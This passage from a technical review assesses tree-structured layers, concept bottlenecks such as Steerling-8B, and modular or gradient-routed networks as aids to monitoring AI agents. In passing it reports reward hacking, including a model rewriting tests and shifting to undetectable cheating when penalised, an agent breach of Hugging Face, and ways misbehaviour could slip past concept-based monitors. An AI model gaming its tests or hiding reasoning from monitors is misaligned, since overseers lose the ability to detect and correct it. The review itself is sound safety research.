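*Exponentially Faster Language Modeling* (2023) applies the idea to BERT, an older language model that analyses text rather than writing it. Each layer has 4,095 neurons arranged in a tree with 12 levels, and each token uses only 12 neurons, one per level. Each neuron computes one number, z, from the hidden state, and the sign of z determines which neuron runs next. The neuron also multiplies its output vector by a function of z and adds the product to the layer's result.

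On GLUE, a set of language tasks, the model averaged 77.3, compared with 79.9 for a dense model trained the same way. About half of the loss came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where the score fell from 48.4 to 37.1. The average on the other tasks fell from 83.8 to 82.3.

Here too, two tokens can take the same branches and get different outputs, because the output depends on the sizes of the 12 numbers as well as their signs. Recording those numbers would fully account for that layer's output for a given token, but attention would still add information from other tokens.

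### Scaling to a billion parameters

The main recent advance is *Dynamic sparsity in tree-structured feed-forward layers at scale* (2026), in which Sedghi, Schiewer and colleagues built tree layers into a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They describe it as the first demonstration of such layers beyond a billion parameters. Each layer runs many small trees in parallel and adds up their outputs.

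They train with hard branch choices from the start. Gradient descent treats each choice as fixed, so no gradient flows through it. A node's weights still improve because the number z that determines the branch also scales the node's output, and a gradient can flow through that scaling.

After training on 26 billion tokens, the dense model had a perplexity of 15.83. Trees of depth 4, which use 5 of every 31 neurons, had a perplexity of 16.61. Trees of depth 6, which use 7 of every 127, had 17.57. Average scores on seven question-answering tests were 43.1% for the dense model, 43.0% for the depth-4 trees and 40.6% for the depth-6 trees. The team also began training tree models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, using less data. Their loss stayed close to that of the dense models, but these runs were too short to show the final difference.

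Training was stable at all these sizes, so the instability that Belcak and Wattenhofer described may no longer be the main obstacle. However, the trees were badly unbalanced, with one path receiving more than half of all visits and another more than 15%. A tree of depth 5 has 32 paths, so recording the path could provide up to 5 bits of information, but visits this uneven limit it to about 3.2 bits.

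Sedghi and colleagues trace the imbalance to GELU, the nonlinear function in each node, which passes on little training signal when z is negative. Applying GELU after adding up the nodes' outputs balanced the trees but made predictions worse, as tests on models with 125 million parameters show:

| Tree depth | Perplexity, ordinary trees | Perplexity, balanced trees | Perplexity, MoE of similar sparsity |
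|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25.9 | 29.7 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 29.8 | 26.7 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 29.3 |

The dense model scored 23.8. A developer who wanted more informative paths would therefore lose more performance, at least with this balancing method.

The table also suggests why developers have had little reason to adopt tree layers. At these sizes, MoE layers predict text at least as well for the same sparsity, and they suit existing hardware better. A graphics processor is fastest when it loads a block of weights once and multiplies it by the hidden states of many tokens. In a tree, neighbouring tokens need different weights, so the processor spends more time fetching them. BERT's tree layers could in theory run 341 times faster than dense ones, but Belcak and Wattenhofer made them only about 3 times faster than the best dense version on a graphics processor. Sedghi and colleagues measured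 a speedup of 8.7 for a single layer of depth 6. In their large training runs, they computed every node and discarded the unused ones, which saves no computation.

The largest language models show no sign of using decision trees. Gao and colleagues' survey of built-in interpretability sorts language model designs into five families, none of them based on trees. Sedghi and colleagues mention interpretability only as a possible benefit and do not test whether a path through a tree reveals anything about the text.

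### A readable path with unreadable tests

A monitor might learn very little even from a complete record of the path. In the coding agent example, "yes, yes, no" is informative because each question is in plain English. In a tree layer, the same record means that a hidden state fell on the positive side of two directions and the negative side of another. Training produced those directions because they helped to predict text, and because of superposition, each one probably responds to several unrelated features.

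The record is also much longer than three answers. In a model with 24 layers, each with 64 trees of depth 6, the path of a single token consists of 64 × 6 × 24 = 9,216 yes-or-no answers. This is compact compared with the hidden states, and a classifier could search it for patterns, but no person could follow it as an argument.

One response is to name the nodes after training. RouterInterp, which Lasy and colleagues developed for MoE experts, could be adapted to do this. It compares texts that lead to a routing choice with texts that don't. For a tree, both kinds would have to come from inputs that reach the node in question, because a node's output can be meaningless for other inputs, as when a node that separates 3s from 8s is given a 7.

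A feature's name needs to be tested on text that wasn't used to choose it. *SAGE* (2025), which names features of language models, uses two such tests. In the first, a language model reads the name and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token of new text. In the second, a language model writes new sentences from the name alone, each of which succeeds if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the feature's strongest known examples. The name "legal language" might pass the second test but fail the first if the feature also responds to recipes.

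Existing names do only moderately well on checks like the first. *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (2026) tested written explanations for all 512 features in a model that runs auctions. On a balanced set of active and inactive cases, predictions based on the explanations had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.67, which the paper describes as comparable to results for language models. About 64% of the predictions were therefore correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

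Errors of this size compound quickly along a path. If each name predicts its node's answer correctly 64% of the time and the errors are independent, the names will predict all three answers correctly on only 26% of inputs to a tree of depth 3. For the 11 choices in one of the BERT layers, the figure is below 1%. Even if each name were right 95% of the time, the names would predict all 11 choices correctly on only 57% of inputs.

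Names might describe whole paths better than single nodes. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues that this is true of MoE models, where one expert handles unrelated concepts but the sequence of experts across layers follows a token's role in the sentence. Nobody seems to have tried this on tree layers.

### What people do with named nodes

Wan and colleagues tested named nodes on new images and with people. They took the names from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by category, so a node above "cat" and "dog" became "mammal". They then tested the tree on kinds of objects that were not in its training data. The node for animals and vehicles sorted 74.8% of them correctly, and the node for carnivores and hoofed animals sorted 67.8%. Another node, labelled as a choice between placental mammals and other vertebrates, sorted 54.9% correctly, little better than chance.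 Some groupings, such as things that usually appear in water, have no suitable noun.

In a survey, people saw explanations for three images and had to find the one that the model had misclassified. They succeeded in 237 of 600 responses when shown the tree's path and in 87 of 600 when shown maps of which pixels had mattered. Random guessing would succeed about 200 times, so the path helped only slightly, and the pixel maps seem to have misled people. Wan and colleagues present the difference between the two as nearly a threefold improvement. The task was harder because the survey hid the last choice on each path, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur.

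Another of their surveys is more worrying for human monitors, because a readable path made people more likely to trust a prediction that was no more likely to be correct. People classified very blurred images with help from two models that always disagreed and were each right 30% of the time. They sided with the model that showed a path in 52% of responses and with the one that showed a pixel map in 28%.

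### Writing the tests in words

A developer can build the tree from tests that people can already read, instead of naming learned directions. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022) did this for text classification in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*. Each node tests whether the text contains any phrase from a short list. To build the list, the usual search finds the best single phrase, GPT-3 suggests about a hundred similar ones, and the algorithm keeps those that don't make the split worse. Building the tree requires no gradients, and the finished tree runs without a language model.

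Human raters rated examples of these lists between 4.2 and 4.6 out of 5 for how well the phrases belonged together, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. But a single tree correctly classified only 57.1% of film-review sentences as positive or negative, compared with 92.4% for a fine-tuned BERT model. Most suggestions failed the screening, which left an average of fewer than one new phrase per list, so a tree can easily miss an opinion expressed in unfamiliar words.

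Morris and colleagues get higher accuracy by having a language model answer a prompt at every node of a decision tree. With the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2, the trees averaged 84.8% on 13 classification tasks, using 6.6 prompts per text, while a single prompt with examples averaged 73.1%. Results were mixed when compared with fine-tuning. A tree of prompts to GPT-2 Large beat a fine-tuned copy of that model on three of eleven tasks, but scored 46.4% on recognising emotions, compared with 81.9% for the fine-tuned copy. *Decomposing Visual Classification* (2025) applies the same method to images.

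These trees use large language models at their nodes without changing the models' architecture. A person can read a node's question, such as "Is this message angry?", and the model's answer, but not how the model arrived at it. Morris and colleagues' main method is even harder to read because its prompts consist of labeled sample texts, and they acknowledge that such nodes are hard to interpret. Concept bottlenecks apply a related approach inside the model, which must compute named concepts and base its prediction on them.

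Readable tests may be more useful in the monitor than in the model it watches. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a coding model write short Python rules, each aimed at examples that the earlier rules got wrong. The result is a weighted list rather than a tree, but its classifications can be explained in a similar way, because each depends only on the rules that match the input and a fixed starting score. With 1,200 training examples, the error on tabular data averaged 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for a conventional rule search that saw equally small samples. A typical list had about 5 to 14 rules.

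Kumar and colleagues cite a case in which investigators preferred simple rules to a language model's judgement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR worked with AI agents to write text-matching patterns that classified the attacking agents' messages. Elsewhere in its report, METR observed that AI agents tended to describe other agents' reasoning and deception too charitably. Fixed patterns apply the same test to every message, and people can check them line by line, but they can match only what the agents write down.

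## Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a neural network where each number stands for a named concept, such as "bone spurs" or "black wings". Everything that affects the prediction must pass through this layer. A decision tree checks conditions one at a time, while a concept bottleneck computes all its concepts at once, and a final step uses them to make the prediction. If the names were accurate and nothing else got through, a monitor that read this layer would have all the information the final step uses.

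Researchers first developed concept bottleneck models mainly for images. In 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and more than 33,000 named concepts. It is the most serious attempt so far to make a general-purpose language model readable in this way.

### Correcting a concept and watching the output change

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the design that later work builds on. The first part of the network turns an input, such as a knee x-ray, into predicted concepts. The second part turns those concepts into an output, such as the severity of arthritis. Every training example needs labels for the concepts as well as for the output, and training reduces two losses together:

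total loss = output error + λ × (sum of the errors in the concepts)

The constant λ sets the weight of the concept loss. At λ = 0, the middle layer need not represent the concepts at all. A developer can convert an existing network simply by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding the concept loss.

Suppose the second part computes severity as 0.5 + 1.5 × (narrowed joint) + 1 × (bone spurs), and the network outputs 1 for both concepts, so the predicted severity is 3. A radiologist who sees that the supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can set that concept to 0, and the prediction falls to 2. Koh and colleagues simulated corrections like this and found that accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. Editing a probe's reading would not change the prediction, because the model doesn't use that reading.

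"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests a design in which the first part of a model predicts concepts from the input and the second part predicts the answer from those concepts. The tests used 36,369 data points from knee x-rays, with 10 clinical concepts, and 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. The paper also compares three ways to train the two parts. They can learn separately from the true labels, the second part can learn from the predictions of the already trained first part, or both can learn together.

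| Network tested by Koh and colleagues | Error in x-ray grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, parts trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Bottleneck, concepts first | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network, attributes read by probes | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The last column is encouraging for monitoring, since linear probes on the ordinary network got nearly three times as many attributes wrong as the bottleneck did. Much of this advantage may come from the labels, though, because the bottleneck networks learned from attribute labels throughout training, while the probes could use only the information the ordinary network retained. A network that learned to predict species and attributes side by side, with no bottleneck, made the fewest species errors, at 16.2%. It can also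 report a bird's attributes, but changing a reported attribute doesn't change the species it predicts.

### What a fixed list leaves out

The bottleneck networks identified birds less accurately because 112 attributes don't capture everything that separates 200 species. Gao and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of strict bottlenecks, which can discard information that the task requires but the attributes don't include.

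In language, the main difficulty is identifying the right concepts. The choice between "of" and "for", or the second half of a surname, depends on details of grammar and context that few people would think to list. The number of concepts is a smaller problem, because seventeen yes-or-no concepts have 131,072 combinations, enough to give each token in a 100,000-token vocabulary its own.

A common way to restore accuracy is to add a side channel, which gives the final step unnamed numbers as well as the concepts. If the side channel in the x-ray network also carried evidence of bone spurs, setting the bone-spur concept to 0 would lower the predicted severity by less than it should. Someone reading the concepts could not explain the part of the prediction that came from the side channel.

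Another remedy represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. According to *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this lets information that the concepts don't capture pass through the bottleneck without a separate side channel. This may be worse for monitoring than a side channel, because the extra information is mixed into vectors labeled as concepts.

Gao and colleagues also cover codebook features, which replace each hidden state with a combination of a few vectors from a learned list. This limits the information that can pass through, and the method needs no labels. But nobody chooses what the vectors mean, and researchers have tested the method only on fairly small language models.

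### Leakage

Leakage is information that passes through a concept bottleneck but isn't part of the named concept. Suppose a network gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both scores mean yes, but the final step can learn to use the difference to tell the two species apart. This is possible because a 16-bit score can carry up to 16 bits of information, while a yes-or-no answer needs only one.

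The training losses allow a concept bottleneck model to store information besides the concepts in its bottleneck. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the network predicts each concept from a separate part of the hidden representation. The concept loss rewards the network for making the concept readable from that part, but doesn't penalise it for storing other information there.

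In the bird results above, the network misidentified 24.3% of birds when Koh and colleagues trained the concepts first and then froze them. Training both parts together let the species loss reshape the concept scores, and the error fell to 19.9%, which closed about two thirds of the gap to the ordinary network. However, the average number of wrong attributes per photograph fell only from about 3.8 to 3.5. The more accurate attributes may explain some of the improvement, but the rest probably comes from species information in the exact values of the scores.

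*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that leakage makes concepts harder to interpret and corrections to them less effective. It lists two remedies, training the model's two parts separately and rounding each concept to yes or no. Both give up some of the accuracy that leakage provides. Some designs make up for this by predicting concepts one at a time, each based on the earlier ones, but this takes longer.

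A concept score can also be accurate for the wrong reason. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concepts back to the input with post-hoc tools and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there. The bird labels may encourage this because Koh and colleagues cleaned them by majority vote. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got that label, so a network can score well on "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak. A monitor trained on similar labels might learn to detect what usually accompanies sabotage instead of sabotage itself.

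### Early concept bottlenecks in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) introduced CB-LLM, which extended the design to text generation and to classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts. Its classifiers matched the accuracy of ordinary models.

To generate text, CB-LLM adds an unnamed channel next to the concepts. Gao and colleagues explain that it uses adversarial training to remove concept-related information from this channel. In this training, a second network learns to predict the concepts from the channel, while the model learns to make those predictions fail. This is close to what a monitor needs, because if "harmful" were a listed concept and the removal worked perfectly, information about harm could reach the final step only through the named neuron. But the removal covers only listed concepts, and a different predictor might still recover information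 that the one used in training missed.

CB-LLM's lists were also short and specific to each task. The list for a dataset of news articles included categories such as world news, sport and business. *Concept Layers* (2025) adds that these models depend on an outside language model to generate the concepts, and that the bottleneck sits at the last layer. Steerling-8B has a far longer list, but its bottleneck is also at the last layer.

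### How Guide Labs built a list of 33,732 concepts

No suitable list existed for general text, so Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built one with a pipeline they call Atlas. It has three stages:

1. The team split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages, most of them about 150 to 256 tokens long. Mistral-Small, an open language model, gave each passage about 10 to 15 short tags, such as "streaks" or "fishing-techniques". This produced 14 million different tags.
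2. A clustering algorithm grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by similarity of meaning. The team discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters. Mistral-Small named and described the others, and merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts.
3. The team trained a smaller model, the annotator, to assign concepts to any passage. They then ran it on about 11 billion passages, which contain more than a trillion tokens.

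The annotator also assigns 126 labels from fixed lists, which brings the total to 33,732. About 80 of these labels describe tone, 38 describe demographic groups, and 8 cover categories that Madsen and colleagues call alignment-relevant. Of the concepts, 38% fall under science and 15% under technology, because the list reflects the topics in the training text.

The annotator's labels are of middling quality. When a language model rated how well they fitted new passages, the average score was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means "moderately present". People gave scores about 0.4 higher on the samples they checked. These ratings cover only the concepts that the annotator assigned, so they don't measure how often it missed one, which matters just as much for monitoring.

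### What people made of the concepts

Madsen and colleagues also checked whether the concepts make sense to people. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words unusually common in its passages. Nine people saw only these words, named each list, and rated from 1 to 5 whether it formed a recognisable concept. Of their 303 ratings, 55% were a 4 or 5, 27% a 3, and 17% a 1 or 2.

Eight people then rated how well names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 and names written by other participants averaged 3.50. Names of similar but wrong concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the team chose them. The comparison with human names favours Atlas somewhat, because Mistral-Small had 50 to 100 tags for each cluster to work from, while the participants who wrote names had only the word list.

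The study supports the claim that many of the concepts are real topics with sensible names. But it tested the names against the training text, before any model was involved, so it can't show that Steerling activates "tax fraud" when a passage is about tax fraud.

### Splitting a token's score

Steerling has 32 ordinary transformer layers, followed by a concept module and then the output layer. (It fills in blocks of 64 blank positions in any order, instead of writing strictly from left to right, but the same module also worked in smaller left-to-right models.) The module takes the last hidden state h and divides it into three vectors:

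h = named part + unnamed part + remainder

For the named part, the module computes an activation between 0 and 1 for each concept, much as a linear probe would. It multiplies each activation by that concept's vector and adds up the results. The unnamed part works the same way, with 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token. The remainder is h minus the named and unnamed parts.

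The output layer computes each token's score by multiplying the hidden state by that token's weight vector. Because this step is linear, the score splits exactly into the contributions of the three parts, and the named contribution splits further into one number per concept.

Suppose a coding agent is choosing between "delete" and "move", and its hidden state has only two numbers, (3, 1). The weight vectors are (1, 2) for "delete" and (1, 0.5) for "move". Two named concepts are active: "file management" at 0.9, with the vector (2, 0), and "data backup" at 0.5, with the vector (0, 1).

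| Part | Share of the hidden state | Score for "delete" | Score for "move" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "File management" | (1.8, 0) | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| "Data backup" | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Unnamed concepts | (0.7, 0.9) | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Remainder | (0.5, −0.4) | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 5.0 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

"File management" contributes more to the score for "delete" than any other named concept, but it doesn't affect the choice between "delete" and "move", because it raises both scores equally and probabilities depend on the differences between scores. A monitor that listed the top named concepts for "delete" would still put it first. "Delete" leads by 1.5, which makes it about 4.5 times as likely as "move", and most of that lead comes from the unnamed concepts.

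The split also constrains the model less than the word "bottleneck" suggests. The remainder is whatever the other two parts leave out, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state, and the output layer receives the same input as it would without the module. Editing a concept's activation therefore works only if the remainder stays fixed, because recalculating the remainder would cancel the edit. The model learns to rely more on the concepts because training randomly drops the remainder part of the time. Removing the remainder altogether made smaller test models clearly less capable, so Madsen and colleagues kept it.

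### How much of a prediction has a name

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a token's score comes from concepts with

concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

where each term is the size of that part's contribution, ignoring its sign. Steerling scores 0.876, and the version fine-tuned to follow instructions scores 0.893. So concepts account for nearly 90% of the total, but this figure counts named and unnamed concepts together. It sets only an upper limit on the named share. In the example above, the concept contribution for "delete" is 5.3/5.6, or about 0.95, while the named share is only 2.8/5.6, or 0.50.

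The unnamed share may be substantial. Training pushes the unnamed part to match whatever in the hidden state the named concepts don't explain, so the metric could approach 1 even if the named concepts did very little. In a test on smaller models, changing only how the model stores the unnamed vectors lowered the concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80.

So if a monitor finds no suspicious named concepts, that is only weak evidence that the run is harmless. The split does let the monitor calculate the named share for every token and detect when the named concepts explain little, and ordinary probes provide no comparable measure. But a low share may also be common on harmless tokens, especially those that depend mostly on grammar.

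Saving the record would take little storage. 32 named concepts take 128 bytes per token, with 16 bits for each concept's number and 16 for its activation, compared with 8,192 bytes for the last hidden state.

### Whether the names fit what the concepts do

A concept's name should describe both when the concept becomes active and what it does to the output. There is little evidence on when Steerling's concepts become active. Its concept loss, which measures how well the concepts' activations predict the annotator's labels, is 0.002. However, the annotator gives each passage only about 8 of the 33,732 labels, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0022. The reported loss is also rounded and averaged over all concepts, so it provides almost no information about how reliably the model detects any one of them. A monitor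 would need true and false positive rates for the particular concepts it watches.

The evidence on what concepts do is better. For a sample of concepts, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most. A language model then rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name on a scale of 1 to 5, where 4 means that most of the tokens fit. The average rating was 3.77 for the base model and 3.81 for the instruction-following one.

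They also added concept vectors to the model's hidden states to see whether it would write about those concepts. On a scale from 0 to 2, the text's match with the concept rose from 0.03 without intervention to 1.07 with it, and to 1.25 after further training that included such interventions. This is causal evidence that the vectors do roughly what their names suggest. Before the further training, however, about a third of concepts, apparently the less frequent ones, never became active at any intervention strength. This is worrying because the concepts a monitor needs to detect are likely to be rare.

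When the team suppressed the concept of academic and commercial publishing by subtracting its vector from the output scores, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. In normal use, the concept therefore also lowers the scores of words unrelated to its name. The team avoided this side effect by subtracting only the positive contributions.

Another of their experiments comes close to measuring leakage in a language model. During training, the program sometimes replaces the model's named activations with the annotator's labels, so that the text-prediction loss can't train those activations to carry other information. The team trained two smaller models, one in which the share of replaced activations fell to half and stayed there, and one in which it fell to zero. The models predicted text about equally well, but the match between names and promoted tokens reached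 about 3.7 in the first and 2.6 in the second.

So the names can stop fitting without visibly affecting the model's abilities, and a developer who checked only benchmark scores would miss it. Steerling kept half of the replacements throughout its main training and phased them out afterwards, and its names still fitted about as well at the end, so the order of training seems to matter. This measure of fit is indirect because it examines the tokens that each concept promotes, not the extra information in its activations.

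### What an output is about and how the model reached it

The named concepts are trained to reproduce the annotator's labels, and the annotator is a model with about 0.6 billion parameters that takes only the text as input. A developer who wanted those labels could run the annotator, which is less than a tenth of Steerling's size, on the output of any language model. Unlike the annotator's labels, Steerling's activations are available before the token appears, and the split shows how much each concept contributed to that token. But the concept loss doesn't train the activations to reveal facts about the model that the text doesn't show.

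Labels based on text also capture topics better than actions. A novel about sabotage would probably activate a "sabotage" concept. An agent that quietly weakens a password check might not, because it writes code about authentication, as an honest agent would. A monitor that watches for this concept might therefore flag the novel and miss the agent. The deception probe that Carmichael cites had a similar problem with texts about deception.

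Another limit is that the module sits after the last layer, and its output goes only to the step that scores tokens. Attention in the 32 layers below carries information from earlier positions to later ones, bypassing the module. A plan formed at layer 15 during one passage can therefore influence a token hundreds of positions later, yet may not appear in any concept. In Sarvam-30B, the harm signal was clearest in the middle layers, which a bottleneck at the end doesn't cover.

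Steerling can also estimate which words in the prompt mattered most to an output, by measuring how the output changes as each word moves from a blank to its actual value. This might show that an instruction on a web page influenced an agent's action, which would be very useful to an investigator. But the method requires repeated passes for each output, and it links the prompt to the output without describing the steps in between. Madsen and colleagues do not claim to explain the whole computation.

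A monitor also can't check for a concept that nobody listed. One of the unnamed concepts might correspond to a new kind of misbehaviour, but someone would have to find it and test what activates it, as with features from a sparse autoencoder. If examples of the misbehaviour are available, it is simpler to train an ordinary probe on the hidden states, which doesn't require a bottleneck.

Further training may weaken the named concepts too. Madsen and colleagues penalise statistical overlap between the named and unnamed parts, to keep information about named concepts out of the unnamed part. The measured overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, even though the penalty still applied. They also suggest that developers could reward a model based on which concepts it uses to make decisions. This carries the same risk that Korbak and colleagues describe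 for chains of thought. If training penalised a concept such as "deception", the model might learn to keep it inactive and carry the same information in the unnamed part or the remainder.

Madsen and colleagues suggest monitoring agents as future work, and none of their four interpretability metrics measures how often misbehaviour is detected. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) argues that the field also lacks a shared benchmark for comparing such designs and a criterion for distinguishing a concept that a model encodes from a feature that merely correlates with it. One possible test is to retrain a model from a different random start and check whether its concepts keep the same roles.

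Steerling would allow a more direct test. Researchers could collect harmful and harmless agent runs on similar topics, then train one classifier on the named activations, another on the named and unnamed activations together, and a third on the full hidden state. The performance gap between the first and third classifiers would show how much of the evidence that a monitor needs from the last layer is missing from the named concepts.

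## Modular and sparsely connected networks

A concept bottleneck at the end of a network reveals little about the layers before it. Researchers have also tried to give those inner layers parts that a monitor could watch separately. Some confine a capability, such as knowledge of virology, to a known group of neurons, so that activity there suggests the model is using it. Others remove nearly all of the network's connections, so that each behaviour depends on a few neurons and a person can trace how they produce it.

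### Choosing which weights learn from which text

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. The program works backwards through the network from the error, calculating a gradient that measures how each weight affects it, and adjusts the weights accordingly. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) restricts this step by multiplying the gradient by a mask as it flows back through chosen layers. The mask is 1 where the network should learn from the example and 0 where it shouldn't. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still helps to make each prediction.

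One experiment trained a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next word was "California", only the first number in the hidden states of layers 6 to 18 could pass the gradient back. Individual numbers in a hidden state normally have no meaning of their own, but this one acquired a meaning, and raising it made the model write about California. The word it promoted most was "California", followed by the names of other states, such as Oregon, Colorado and Texas.

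Cloud and colleagues had routed only "California". They attribute the spread to related words to an effect they call absorption. Once a region contains a useful feature, the model also uses it on related text and is less likely to learn the same feature elsewhere. Absorption lets developers localise a subject without labelling every example, but it also makes the label inexact, so an alarm for California might go off for Texas.

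Cloud and colleagues found a more serious problem in a larger test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Removing those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text related to bioweapons, but by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages. The model evidently relied on the "virology" neurons for much more than virology. The masks kept virology words from training the other neurons in those layers, but let ordinary text train the virology neurons.

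Brief retraining on ordinary text repaired most of the general damage. Even after further training on two examples of bioweapons-related text, the loss on that kind of text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. That may be good enough for removing a capability, but a monitor has to watch the neurons while the model is using them, and they would probably be active on many kinds of harmless text.

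### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version with researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere. They reserve some attention heads and neurons in every layer for a target subject, and treat each piece of training text according to its label:

| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Uses the whole network | Only the reserved weights |
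| Labelled as another subject | Sets the reserved weights to zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | Uses the whole network | All weights |

Setting the reserved weights to zero on other subjects teaches the model to manage without them, so removing them later does less damage.

The first test used children's stories in English and Spanish. In a 64-million-parameter model, Shilov and colleagues reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons per layer for Spanish. They also left some Spanish text unlabelled, to imitate a classifier that misses some of its targets. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they removed the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the ratio of these numbers:

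leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007

Leakage stayed at or below 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

For a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved some of its weights for biology. With those weights removed, the model predicted biology articles worse than a model that had never trained on them. It also did worse on biology than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment, while keeping more knowledge of the last three subjects than that model had. Restoring its knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million for a model that had unlearned biology by a common method after training. On general subjects, it performed like an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute.

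These models are far smaller than commercial ones, and Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, so the results don't show whether removal would stop a model from carrying out a dangerous task.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the approach up to 5 billion parameters. They add several small modules to the feed-forward part of each layer, one per subject:

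output = core(h) + sum of m(i) × module(i)(h)

Here h is the hidden state, and m(i) is 1 if the developer has switched module i on and 0 otherwise. One 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching a module off had nearly the same effect as never training on its subject, so a single training run produced a model with 16 possible combinations of knowledge. When half the training text was unlabelled, the method isolated the subjects better than filtering out the labelled text. Roland and colleagues describe the research as preliminary. Anthropic has not used it in production models, and nobody has yet worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions.

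### Whether activity in a module could raise an alarm

Cloud and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a monitor could detect the use of a capability from strong activity in its module, but they didn't test this. The most detailed proposal so far is Watts and Sokol's *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (November 2026). It describes a model in which a router sends each token to specialist modules several layers deep, such as one for virology and one for hacking. Shared layers before and after these modules contain experts trained on subjects such as deception and long-term planning. The monitor checks the routing record, especially for dangerous knowledge combined with strategic reasoning.

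Requiring both signals should cause fewer false alarms than using either alone. Suppose the virology module is active in 1% of harmless runs and the deception experts in 5%. If these were independent, both would be active in 0.05% of harmless runs, which is still too many if harmful runs are as rare as in the earlier examples. The true share could be higher, since a novelist writing about a bioterrorist might activate both.

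Watts and Sokol have not built the model. Their first proposed experiment would test whether monitoring module activity can reveal the use of a capability when the model writes no reasoning. Nobody seems to have published a detection rate or a false positive rate for this kind of alarm.

The removal experiments can't fill this gap. A good alarm needs a module that is active whenever the model uses the capability and inactive otherwise. If removing the module destroys the capability, that is evidence that it meets the first requirement, but it could still be active on unrelated text, such as recipes and football reports.

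Training so far has done little to keep modules inactive on text outside their subject. In selective gradient masking, the reserved weights are set to zero when the model processes text labelled as another subject, so they never learn to stay inactive on it. Roland and colleagues' design has no learned router, and every token goes through every module that the developer has switched on. A monitor would therefore have no routing record to read and would have to compare the size of each module's output with a chosen threshold. A penalty on unnecessary activity might help. Cloud and colleagues used one in a small network for images of handwritten digits, where it encouraged two halves of a layer to specialise in different digits.

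A monitor also can't infer intent from the use of a virology module, because a vaccine researcher needs it too. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, come closer to what a monitor of agents needs by localising reward hacking, a kind of misconduct in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. They gave a model two sets of new neurons and used a simple program to detect cheating. When the program flagged an attempt, only one set, the "forget" adapter, learned from it.

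The main test used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles in which the model could cheat by rewriting the test for its own answer. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts with both adapters on, and almost never with the forget adapter removed. When the researchers instead penalised the attempts that the program flagged, the model switched to a form of cheating that the program couldn't detect, and used it about 26% of the time. Gradient routing avoids rewarding this evasion because the flags affect only where the model learns, not the reward.

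If the forget adapter were active mainly during cheating, it could be a useful alarm. Ward and colleagues removed it without testing this. Attempts that weren't flagged, including honest ones, trained both adapters, so the forget adapter may also be active during honest work. Ward and colleagues note that the forget adapter may absorb skills the task requires.

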